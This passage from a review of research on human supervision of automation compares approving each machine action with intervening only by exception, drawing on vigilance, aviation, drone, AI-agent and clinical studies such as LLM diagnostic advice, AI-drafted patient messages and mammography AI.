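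The efficient detection in the second experiment also seems to conflict with Mackworth's results. One likely reason is that its signals lasted longer. The clock's skip was over in a moment, whereas a faulty gauge stays wrong long enough for someone to look away and back. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detections don't decline over a watch when signals persist.

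### Taking over after a failure

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied how people perform after automation fails. Students made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. The five levels of automation were none, advice, action with the student's consent, action unless the student vetoed it, and full automation. The system then failed, and the students had to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured the students' decision time and situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next.

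The more automation students had worked with, the longer they then took to decide and the lower their situation awareness was. Both results had a rank correlation of −0.84 with the level of automation, on a scale where −1 means that every step up made things worse. Intermediate levels, which kept the student involved in the decision, did less harm than full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, since people understand a situation better when they have to work it out. If so, even a rested, sceptical supervisor could lose situation awareness.

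The pattern did not hold up well in Endsley and David Kaber's follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which used a faster-moving control task. The level of automation had almost no relation to how well people recovered, and situation awareness tended to be better at higher levels.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to look for an overall trend in such conflicting results. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher when the machine took on later stages of the work, which ran from gathering information to carrying out an action, or did more within a stage. The table gives the average rank correlations.

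| Outcome | Experiments | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, with the automation working | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance when the automation worked and worse performance when it failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher the tree, the farther it falls. The evidence that more automation reduces situation awareness is weaker than the average result suggests, since five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

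The correlations show the direction of an effect but not its size. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. A hospital therefore can't use a correlation of −0.34 to estimate how many seconds or patients it would lose in a breakdown. The breakdowns were also total, so the figure applies to a nurse who has to dose heparin by hand after the software goes down. It is little help in predicting whether the nurse would notice a single wrong dose from software that seemed to be working.

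The harm was greatest in the experiments most relevant to approval, which compared automation that only analyses information with automation that helps select an action. In these experiments, the correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68 and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The individual results suggest that the second correlation comes from only two experiments, so it needs more support.

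If the boundary is real, software that displays a clotting time is on the safer side of it, and software that recommends a new heparin rate is on the less safe side, whether clinicians approve each change or only monitor. People who choose the action themselves seem to understand the situation better, and an approver has mostly given up that choice. Experiments that directly compare approval with intervention by exception are needed to show whether approvers keep any advantage over monitors.

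Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex work. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so researchers should study the work itself and derive principles from it. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off and argues that refining the model can address some of the concerns about its usefulness to designers. Neither position settles the matter for hospitals, but Jamieson and Skraaning have a point about the evidence, because 14 of the 18 experiments used students as participants.

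### Dull tasks, untrained people and enforced watching

One objection to the vigilance experiments is that anyone would stop paying attention to a pointer on a blank dial, whereas real supervision is more varied. Variety can matter a great deal, and making the task more complex can evidently help or hurt performance. In experiments by Jack Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their detection declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout. When Harry Jerison had people monitor three displays, their performance started to fall from the first signal.

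Grier and colleagues (2003) argue that people fail at vigilance tasks because sustained watching takes effort and wears them out, not because they get bored and their minds go blank. Researchers used to regard these tasks as tedious but undemanding. Grier and colleagues also note that signals make up 2% to 5% of events in typical experiments and may be rarer still in real work, so the experiments may be easier than real monitoring in this respect.

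Lack of training is a better objection to some experiments than to others, and it doesn't apply to the radar operators whose failures prompted the research. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice doesn't remove it. Training can, however, help people keep detecting specific signals. Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they detected certain signals automatically, and their performance on those signals then held steady for a whole session. This probably works best for a signal that always looks the same, but a clotting time may or may not be suspicious, depending on the patient, the last dose and who drew the blood.

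Peter Hancock raises a more fundamental objection in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013). Hancock calls the vigilance decrement "iatrogenic", the medical word for an illness caused by treatment. An experimenter orders someone to watch a display that no one would choose to watch, the person sensibly adjusts to those conditions, and the experimenter records the adjustment as a failing. On this view, the decline is not a limit of human attention, and the people who design the displays should correct it, rather than those who have to watch them.

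Older findings fit this account. In 1978, Angus Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that participants typically expect and report too many signals at first, then bring their reports into line with the true rate. Part of the decline in detection may therefore come from participants learning how rare signals are. A clinician who has used the same software for a year would already know this, so their detection rate might be low from the start of a shift and stay there.

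Hancock's argument offers little reassurance to anyone planning to put a clinician on the loop, however. Hancock accepts that people detect less when they are made to watch, and this would include a nurse told to watch an automatic pump. If Hancock is right, the hospital has created the problem and should redesign the job. The problem also occurs outside the laboratory, since radar operators had it before anyone studied it in an experiment.

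### A clinician with other work to do

Clinicians who supervise a machine are usually doing several other things as well, so the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues resembles their situation more closely than Mackworth's does. Other work doesn't always impair monitoring. Paul Bakan found in 1959 that people on watch missed fewer signals when an extra job kept them attentive. The effect presumably depends on whether the extra job merely keeps someone alert or competes for the attention needed to supervise the machine, as caring for a ward full of other patients does. The assumption that supervising is undemanding may also be wrong. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that some studies of drivers supervising partly automated cars found workload too low, while others found it about the same as in manual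 driving.

The percentages from these experiments, such as Mackworth's 10% decline, shouldn't be applied to a 12-hour shift full of interruptions, some of which may restore attention. *Vigilance Research Beyond the Laboratory* (2026) offers practical guidance on studying vigilance in settings where researchers have less control.

The effect of how long a fault stays visible probably does carry over to clinical work. If software wrongly cuts a heparin drip from 14 to 12 units, the 12 stays on the display until somebody changes it, so a nurse can catch the error by looking at any time before the patient clots. Supervising a slow infusion therefore mainly requires checking often enough. A single large injection is closer to the skip of Mackworth's pointer, which observers could see only if they were watching when it happened.

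The pace of events differs too. In vigilance experiments, events typically occur between 5 and 60 times a minute, and a faster pace tends to make the decline steeper. A nurse monitoring a patient on heparin sees a new clotting time about every six hours. A doctor approving cases at 9 seconds each sees nearly seven a minute, which is within the laboratory range. In pace, the doctor's job is therefore more like a vigilance experiment than the nurse's is.

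Having to respond to every case doesn't seem to be enough to stop people from missing more targets over time. In a 1979 experiment, Parasuraman played people 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes and had them rate how confident they were that each one was a target. Correct detections fell over time in all four versions of the task. However, the sounds came at a fixed pace, while a doctor can stop and think about a recommendation that looks odd if the queue leaves time.

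## Experiments comparing approval with intervention by exception

Most direct comparisons of approval (or "consent") with intervention by exception come from aviation. In studies of pilots and drone operators, intervention by exception means that the automation acts unless the person stops it, as at Sheridan's level 6. In studies of air traffic control, it means that controllers leave aircraft alone until a problem needs their attention, which is closer to how a clinician works when seeing only flagged patients.

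### What pilots say they want

In 2000 Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter published a survey of 206 airline pilots, who compared consent, exception and full automation as ways of running a cockpit. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often citing control as the reason. When they imagined high time pressure, a high workload or a task that mattered little, their preferences shifted toward exception.

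That shift is partly sensible, because a pilot with time to spare loses little by having to approve an action, whereas a busy pilot may delay a necessary one. But lack of time and low stakes are separate reasons for giving up approval, and in medicine urgent decisions often have high stakes. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest has almost no time and the patient's life is at stake, so the pilots' answers offer little guidance.

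About 78% of the pilots said that automation had surprised them at some point, and many said overriding it was too easy, too difficult, or both. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, Olson (2001) reports from related work with Sarter that more than three-quarters of the override problems pilots reported concerned reprogramming the automation, not taking manual control. A nurse may likewise stop a heparin pump easily but struggle to get the software to resume at the right dose.

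A survey records what pilots like and remember, however. They may prefer consent and still be poor at it.

### Why pilots approved faulty actions

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested how well pilots handle consent. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the clearance itself contained incompatible goals, and in others the flight deck automation implemented a reasonable clearance inappropriately. The pilots could refuse or stop what the machine proposed.

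Pilots often failed to notice conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation implemented a clearance, and were most likely to miss such a fault when the automation did more than they expected.

The pilots missed many conflicts even though every descent had one, a much higher rate than on ordinary flights, so rarity can hardly be the main explanation. Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to both poor feedback from the automation and pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

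According to Olson, the second problem arises because pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to check particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they expect, rather than scan all their instruments. They therefore have no reason to look where an unexpected change has occurred.

For example, when a pilot changes the landing runway, the flight computer on some aircraft deletes the altitude restrictions the pilot had stored for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old restrictions useless. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the pilot to follow them. A pilot who checks the runway sees that it is correct, approves the change and may then miss an assigned altitude.

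Suppose heparin software works in a similar way. A clinician approves a cut from 14 to 12 units, and the software treats this as a new order and cancels the blood test due in six hours. The clinician sees the 12 they expected and approves both changes. To catch the error, they would have to ask what else had changed, which they would be unlikely to do unless they already knew about this quirk of the software.

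Olson also reports results from a 1999 simulator study that was Olson's own doctoral work and appears to be the same experiment. Nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours on the aircraft were the least likely to notice when the automation behaved inappropriately. Olson tentatively suggests that they had forgotten some of their training and did not yet have enough experience to make up for it. If that is right, a hospital shouldn't assume that the newest users need the most help.

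Another result is relevant to software that fills in an order for someone to approve. When the system loaded clearances automatically, pilots were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above their current one. The aircraft then climbed, and some pilots lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Entering a number by hand is tedious and causes its own errors, but it gives the person a reason to think about the number.

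The experiment had no group that intervened by exception, so it can't show whether the same pilots would have caught more or fewer errors by monitoring. A pilot who doesn't expect the computer to delete an altitude restriction will probably overlook the deletion under either arrangement. But the experiment does show that trained professionals don't reliably catch errors when a machine waits for their approval.

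### Drone operators under three arrangements

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. Twelve people worked under all three while supervising one, two or four simulated drones on a mission to find targets. The automated advice was always correct for some participants and correct 95% of the time for others, and nobody told them which they had.

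Consent produced better performance than both alternatives. A later review, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007), reports that it also produced the highest ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. The result fits the idea that people understand a situation better when they take part in the decisions, and it is the best experimental support for approval over exception.

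Ruff's 2002 study is still one small experiment, and accounts of its 2004 follow-up differ. The 2007 review groups the two studies as favouring management by consent. But Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write that the second study found no difference, and they describe the overall results for management by exception as mixed. The discrepancy is odd because the two papers share two authors. Counting the follow-up as a replication would be unwise.

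Four drones also generate fewer decisions than a busy clinic. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that requiring consent can overload an operator as the number of vehicles grows, because the operator must approve every action. They also describe a 2006 study by Dunlap and colleagues, in which operators approved plans proposed by four, six or eight combat drones. The operators showed automation bias even though the drones needed their approval. They got used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and they destroyed more things that weren't targets under higher levels of automation.

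An experiment by Cummings and Mitchell seems to contradict the 2002 result. Twelve participants, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Each participant used one of four versions of the control software, with only three people per version. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator used a veto, which became available up to 30 seconds beforehand. In the next most automated version, the software highlighted busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes, but the operator armed and fired the weapons. When there were many unexpected events, the operators using this second version performed worst.

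Cummings and Mitchell treat the second group as closest to consent. The comparison is loose, because the software gave advice about the timetable rather than preparing a shot and waiting for permission to fire. They attribute the poor scores mainly to operators repeatedly asking to postpone attacks, apparently because the display drew attention to bottlenecks that might never occur. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against that display than against requiring approval.

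Cummings and Mitchell's count of wrongly destroyed targets is more relevant. Operators occasionally received a message that a target was no longer on the list. Those in the exception group had to remember the message and veto the attack. They destroyed more cancelled targets than the two middle groups, even though they answered questions about the current situation best. Cummings and Mitchell suspect complacency, and conclude that intervention by exception may be unsuitable where a wrong automatic action has very serious consequences.

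The suspicion is reasonable, but the data are too limited to support it. Participants destroyed eight wrong targets in total, seven of them in the busier sessions, and the differences between versions weren't statistically significant. The manual group also destroyed more wrong targets than the middle groups, even though it had no automatic firing to be complacent about.

### The dilemma of stepping in

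An operator with a 30-second veto knows when to decide, but a supervisor who waits for exceptions also has to judge when a situation has become exceptional. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), Dekker and Woods examined what that judgement would involve for air traffic controllers under "free flight", a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes while controllers dealt only with problems.

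Nobody had built such a system, so Dekker and Woods staged incidents that could happen in one. In the incident they describe most fully, four working controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher gathered around a static radar picture, with mock pages from a future rulebook. An aircraft had lost its radio just after reporting a climb, and its altitude reporting and collision avoidance equipment might have failed too. Rush-hour traffic was heading across its path. The group had no time limit for deciding what to do.

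One controller wanted to take direct control of all the incoming aircraft at once and keep them five miles apart. Others replied that this would be a "mad scramble" and would waste airspace. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would overload the controllers with messages. Controlling only the leading aircraft might make things worse, since those behind would still choose their own routes. Even a general warning was hard to word, because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. Eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

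Dekker and Woods conclude that this kind of supervisor is in a double bind. Controllers who step in early have little evidence to justify it, and must restrict many aircraft because they can't yet tell which ones the problem will affect. If they wait until they know, they have very little time to give detailed instructions to the few aircraft involved. When to intervene, how many aircraft to control and how much authority to take from the pilots are decisions that constrain one another.

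A hospital could face the same dilemma. Suppose software adjusts heparin doses for 20 patients, and a pharmacist sees two odd clotting times within an hour. The laboratory's analyser may be faulty, or the two patients may be unusual. Stopping the software means dosing all 20 patients by hand because of a suspicion. Waiting for more results could leave several patients on the wrong dose for hours, and staff would then have to correct each one individually.

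The dilemma is milder for a single patient on a slow drip. A nurse can easily repeat the blood test, and changing the dose doesn't put other patients at risk the way moving one aircraft can endanger others.

An automatic alarm doesn't remove the problem, since somebody still has to choose the threshold. A low threshold sets off the alarm before anyone can tell whether the case matters, while a high one makes the person take over in the middle of a crisis. Hospitals already face this trade-off with bedside alarms. Dekker and Woods add that a threshold makes the system fully automatic before the alarm and fully manual after it. They would prefer a machine that continuously displays how hard it is working to keep things on target, so that the supervisor can get involved gradually.

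#### Anomalies and exceptions

Dekker and Woods distinguish anomalies from exceptions, which engineers often confuse. An anomaly is a departure from normal or expected behaviour in the process itself, such as two aircraft getting too close. An exception is a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is handling it badly, or soon will be. Two converging aircraft may need no help from a controller if their pilots have seen each other and are turning away.

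For heparin, the process is the patient's clotting and the software is in charge of it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Clotting time | What the software has done | Abnormal result? | Reason to step in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too long | Cut the rate once, and the next result is closer to the target | Yes | No |
| Too long | Cut the rate three times, and each result is longer than the last | Yes | Yes |
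| On target | Raised the rate after every test to keep it there | No | Probably |
| On target | Left the rate alone | No | No |

An alarm based on clotting time would flag the first two patients and miss the third. The first flag is a nuisance, because the software is already dealing with the problem. The third patient may need a doctor most, because something is making heparin less effective and the software's higher doses mask it. An alarm based on the software's recent actions might catch this patient. Designing an alarm that predicts whether the software will handle whatever happens next is much harder.

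Supervisors may also learn little from experience. If a nurse steps in early and the patient does well, nobody finds out whether the software would have managed on its own. Dekker and Woods expect people to wait longer and longer until a close call frightens them into stepping in early again.

Dekker and Woods analysed how experts reasoned but didn't measure how often they succeeded. Only a handful of practitioners took part, none had used the new rules in real work, and there was no comparison group working under consent. Dekker and Woods argue that training couldn't remove the dilemma, but they didn't test this. On the other hand, their participants had unlimited time and one another's advice, so a lone controller would probably find the job harder. A 1976 report on newly automated steelworks had already found that supervisors often let problems escalate because they didn't know how their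 own actions would interact with the automatic corrections.

Approval avoids part of this difficulty because the software stops at a set point in every case. The clinician still has to decide whether the proposal is right, but does not have to decide when to step in.

### Recent experiments with AI agents

Interest in these arrangements has revived with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps and often ask the user for permission along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated prompts. It is a position paper that draws on other research, so it doesn't measure how quickly the fatigue sets in or how many errors people miss as a result.

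*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest relevant experiment. It analyses results from 248 members of the public who used an agent for six simulated errands, and excludes others who failed attention checks or produced unusually poor plans. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants approved or corrected each action, while others had to accept whatever the agent did. The second group was out of the loop rather than on it, so the experiment compares approval with no oversight. The table shows how often errands were completed correctly when participants could not edit the plan.

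| Errand | Agent's plan | Automatic execution | Approval of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% |
| Setting an alarm | Correct | 95% | 89% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 98% | 91% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% |

Approval made a statistically significant difference to correct completion only for the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Even there, more than three-quarters of the approvers got a wrong result. Approvers did more than click through, since 114 of the 124 people who could change the agent's actions did so at least once.

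The currency errand showed a different limit of approval. The agent's plan put two exchanges into a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it never submitted the other exchange for approval. None of the 64 approvers in this comparison completed the errand correctly. Clinicians who approve orders one at a time face the same problem. If heparin software fails to order a follow-up blood test, for example, the clinician has no order to review.

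These figures come from GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones, and from people doing unfamiliar errands for small bonuses, so they don't predict how often a pharmacist would catch errors. But they show that people can put effort into approving a machine's actions, correct some of them and still get no better results on average.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has a design much closer to the comparison that hospitals need. Participants follow an assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day of email, calendar changes and travel. One group allows or denies every action. For another, the assistant carries out whatever it judges to fit the request and asks only when it is unsure. A third group sets standing rules in advance. Because the actions are the same for all groups, differences between the groups should come from how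 they give permission.

The second group's task resembles intervention by exception, with the machine choosing the exceptions. If the assistant is confident but wrong, the person gets no prompt. The session takes about 15 minutes, and the instructions compare the task to supervising a new assistant, which might put people on their guard. An experiment like this compares new, forewarned users, so it can't reproduce the complacency of someone who has approved the same software's recommendations for a year.

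Other recent experiments are less useful here. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), participants either approved every message an agent wrote, approved only potentially sensitive ones, or watched without being able to intervene. These conditions suit the comparison, but privacy concerns and trust are poor substitutes for the share of errors people catch, since people may trust a system most when they overlook its mistakes. Qasemzadeh's master's project, *The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (2026), found that people completed an exam registration form faster and with fewer errors when software did more of the work. But even in the "execution" condition they accepted or rejected the software's choice, so no group was monitoring.

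Two studies help explain how supervision of agents fails. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped, mainly because people often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. However, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, often missing actions because the screen changed so fast. Someone watching software place a rapid series of orders might have the same problem, though a nurse supervising a slow infusion wouldn't. Preliminary research with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users can later describe having checked an agent less carefully, but may not realise it at the time. If clinicians are similar, asking them whether they are still paying attention won't reveal much.

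### The missing trial with clinicians

None of these experiments used clinicians. No well-known trial has randomly assigned clinicians to either approve or monitor the same medical software's recommendations and then counted the errors they caught, although a small or obscure one may exist.

Such a trial would be difficult to run, partly because good software makes few errors. Suppose that approvers catch 60% of errors and supervisors catch 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 385 errors in each group. At one error per 100 recommendations, that means about 38,500 recommendations per group. The real number would be higher, because this calculation assumes that catches are independent, and catches by the same clinician aren't.

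Researchers could plant more errors in a simulation, as Olson and Sarter did, without putting patients at risk. But people detect a larger share of errors when errors are common, so both groups would probably perform better than they would on a ward. If frequent errors helped one group more than the other, the arrangement that did better in the simulation could be the worse one on a ward.

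## Studies of clinicians approving machine recommendations

Studies of clinicians can show how well approval works, even without a trial that compares it with monitoring. A clinician may approve a wrong recommendation because they did not look at it closely, had too little time, lacked a crucial piece of information, or had no practical way to act on a doubt. The case against monitoring is about inattention, but a shortage of time, information or authority could undermine either arrangement.

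### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors were offered the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

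Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnoses, use of evidence and recommended next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

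These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If so, and if the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered the average by about 28 points in the cases where it appeared.

Lack of time probably doesn't explain much of this, because the doctors had more than 12 minutes per case. They were free to ignore the advice, but about 70% of each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The result is good evidence of automation bias but weaker evidence of inattention, since a doctor can read a wrong recommendation carefully and find it convincing.

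The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The doctors wrote their own diagnoses, which probably takes more thought than approving an order that software has prepared.

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, suggests that part of the problem was a lack of information. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians received six cases with recommendations from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, derived from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to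 13.9). Unlike an ordinary "approve" button, the ratings gave doctors a clue about which recommendations to check more carefully.

### Drafts that doctors send to patients

Many US health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, and the draft goes nowhere until a clinician sends it. This is approval in the strict sense. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested it in a simulation with 20 primary care doctors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Each doctor reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors:

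- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients and missed, on average, about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

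Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited a faulty draft, perhaps to adjust its tone, and left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as proof of careful review would have wrongly concluded that these doctors had checked the drafts carefully.

The four errors probably test different abilities. Anyone reading closely could spot the misspelt name, but recognising the outdated vaccination advice requires knowing the current guidance. The signs of ketoacidosis were in the patient's message, so the doctors who missed them had the information they needed. But some doctors might also have missed the diagnosis if they had written replies from scratch, and the simulation had no such group for comparison.

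Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have suffered a "vigilance decrement" because most drafts were sound. "Complacency" seems the better word, since they are describing the effect of a reliable machine. The explanation is a guess, because the experiment didn't vary how often the drafts were wrong. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts. If real drafts are wrong less often, doctors would tend to catch an even smaller share of the errors in practice, because of the low-prevalence effect.

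Clinicians in practice seem more selective than these results suggest. Patricia Garcia and colleagues studied 162 clinicians who had AI drafts in their real inboxes, and Physician's Weekly reports that on average they used only 20% of the drafts, although this figure doesn't show whether those were the sound ones. They saved no time on reading or writing.

Checking a draft properly may also take longer than the hospital expects. Dartmouth researchers compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies in a set of 146,000 messages. *AI-drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, reports their finding that editing a draft could take longer than writing the reply from scratch. If a hospital buys the software to save time and gives doctors less time for messages, they can keep up only by checking less.

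### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In the best-known earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, they also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

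| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these percentages to practice, because the AI was simulated. The radiologists also never read the same mammograms unaided, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 they would otherwise have got right.

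In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, using a commercial AI tool. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with it, while cameras tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these (about 10) without the AI and 39% (five to six) with it.

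In the 14 cases where the AI made the opposite error, marking healthy tissue as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI, compared with 21% without it. So they didn't simply do what the software suggested. They seem to have questioned its marks but taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. That second tendency is the half of automation bias that matters most for supervision by exception, where a clinician never opens an unflagged case.

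Eye tracking is one of the few direct measures of attention. In cases where the AI missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on the image 0.44 times a second with the AI and 0.47 times without it. That is only about 6% less often, while detection fell by almost half. Reduced searching may partly explain the drop in detection, but some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

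The AI round always came second, so some other change over the six weeks could have contributed. The readers also had limited experience with AI, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. With more experience, they might learn when to distrust it.

Results from other studies differ on how much experience protects people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked a bulge that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 23.3% of scans unremarkable, down from 63.3%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. But each figure is based on only 30 readings, and the study tested false alarms, which the experienced mammography readers also resisted.

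Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research at Columbia University which found that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Some hospitals might therefore want clinicians to record their own judgement before seeing the recommendation.

#### Results in real screening programmes

Planted errors show what happens when the machine is wrong, but a screening programme also benefits when it is right. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* collects results from national and regional programmes, given as cancers detected per 1,000 women screened.

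| Programme | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Sweden (MASAI trial) | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| Germany (PRAIM study) | 5.7 | 6.7 |

Radiologists who sometimes follow wrong suggestions can therefore still find more cancers with AI than without it. But these studies measure the combined performance of radiologist and machine, and don't report what share of the machine's errors the radiologists caught. Only the Swedish study was a randomised trial.

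Radiologists can also overrule the machine when it is right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI acted as the first reader and a radiologist as the second. The second readers missed 45 cancers in 1,760 observations, and the AI had correctly flagged 13 of those cancers. In those 13 cases, the radiologists erred while exercising the judgement that approval requires.

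### A doctor's signature on an AI consultation

Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) studied approval of whole consultations in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Under their "asynchronous oversight", a doctor reviews the case after the AI has interviewed the patient, instead of following the conversation live. This is still approval because the patient gets no diagnosis or treatment plan until the doctor authorises it.

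The AI system, g-AMIE, takes the patient's history by text message. It forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to narrow the list, but it is not allowed to tell the patient these diagnoses or recommend a test or treatment. A separate AI agent screens every reply and rewrites any that contain such advice. In one consultation, a patient with stomach pain mentioned vomit that looked like coffee grounds, a sign of internal bleeding, and asked whether it could be cancer. The system replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review the conversation.

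The system then writes a clinical note, with its diagnoses and plan, and a draft message to the patient. The doctor sees both beside the full transcript and can edit them. The doctor then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The study tested this with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kinds of documents. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the documents before and after the reviewers edited them.

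| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Raters judged overall quality after review favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

The comparison with human interviewers isn't quite fair, because doctors normally discuss possible diagnoses with patients and weren't trained to avoid doing so. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities.

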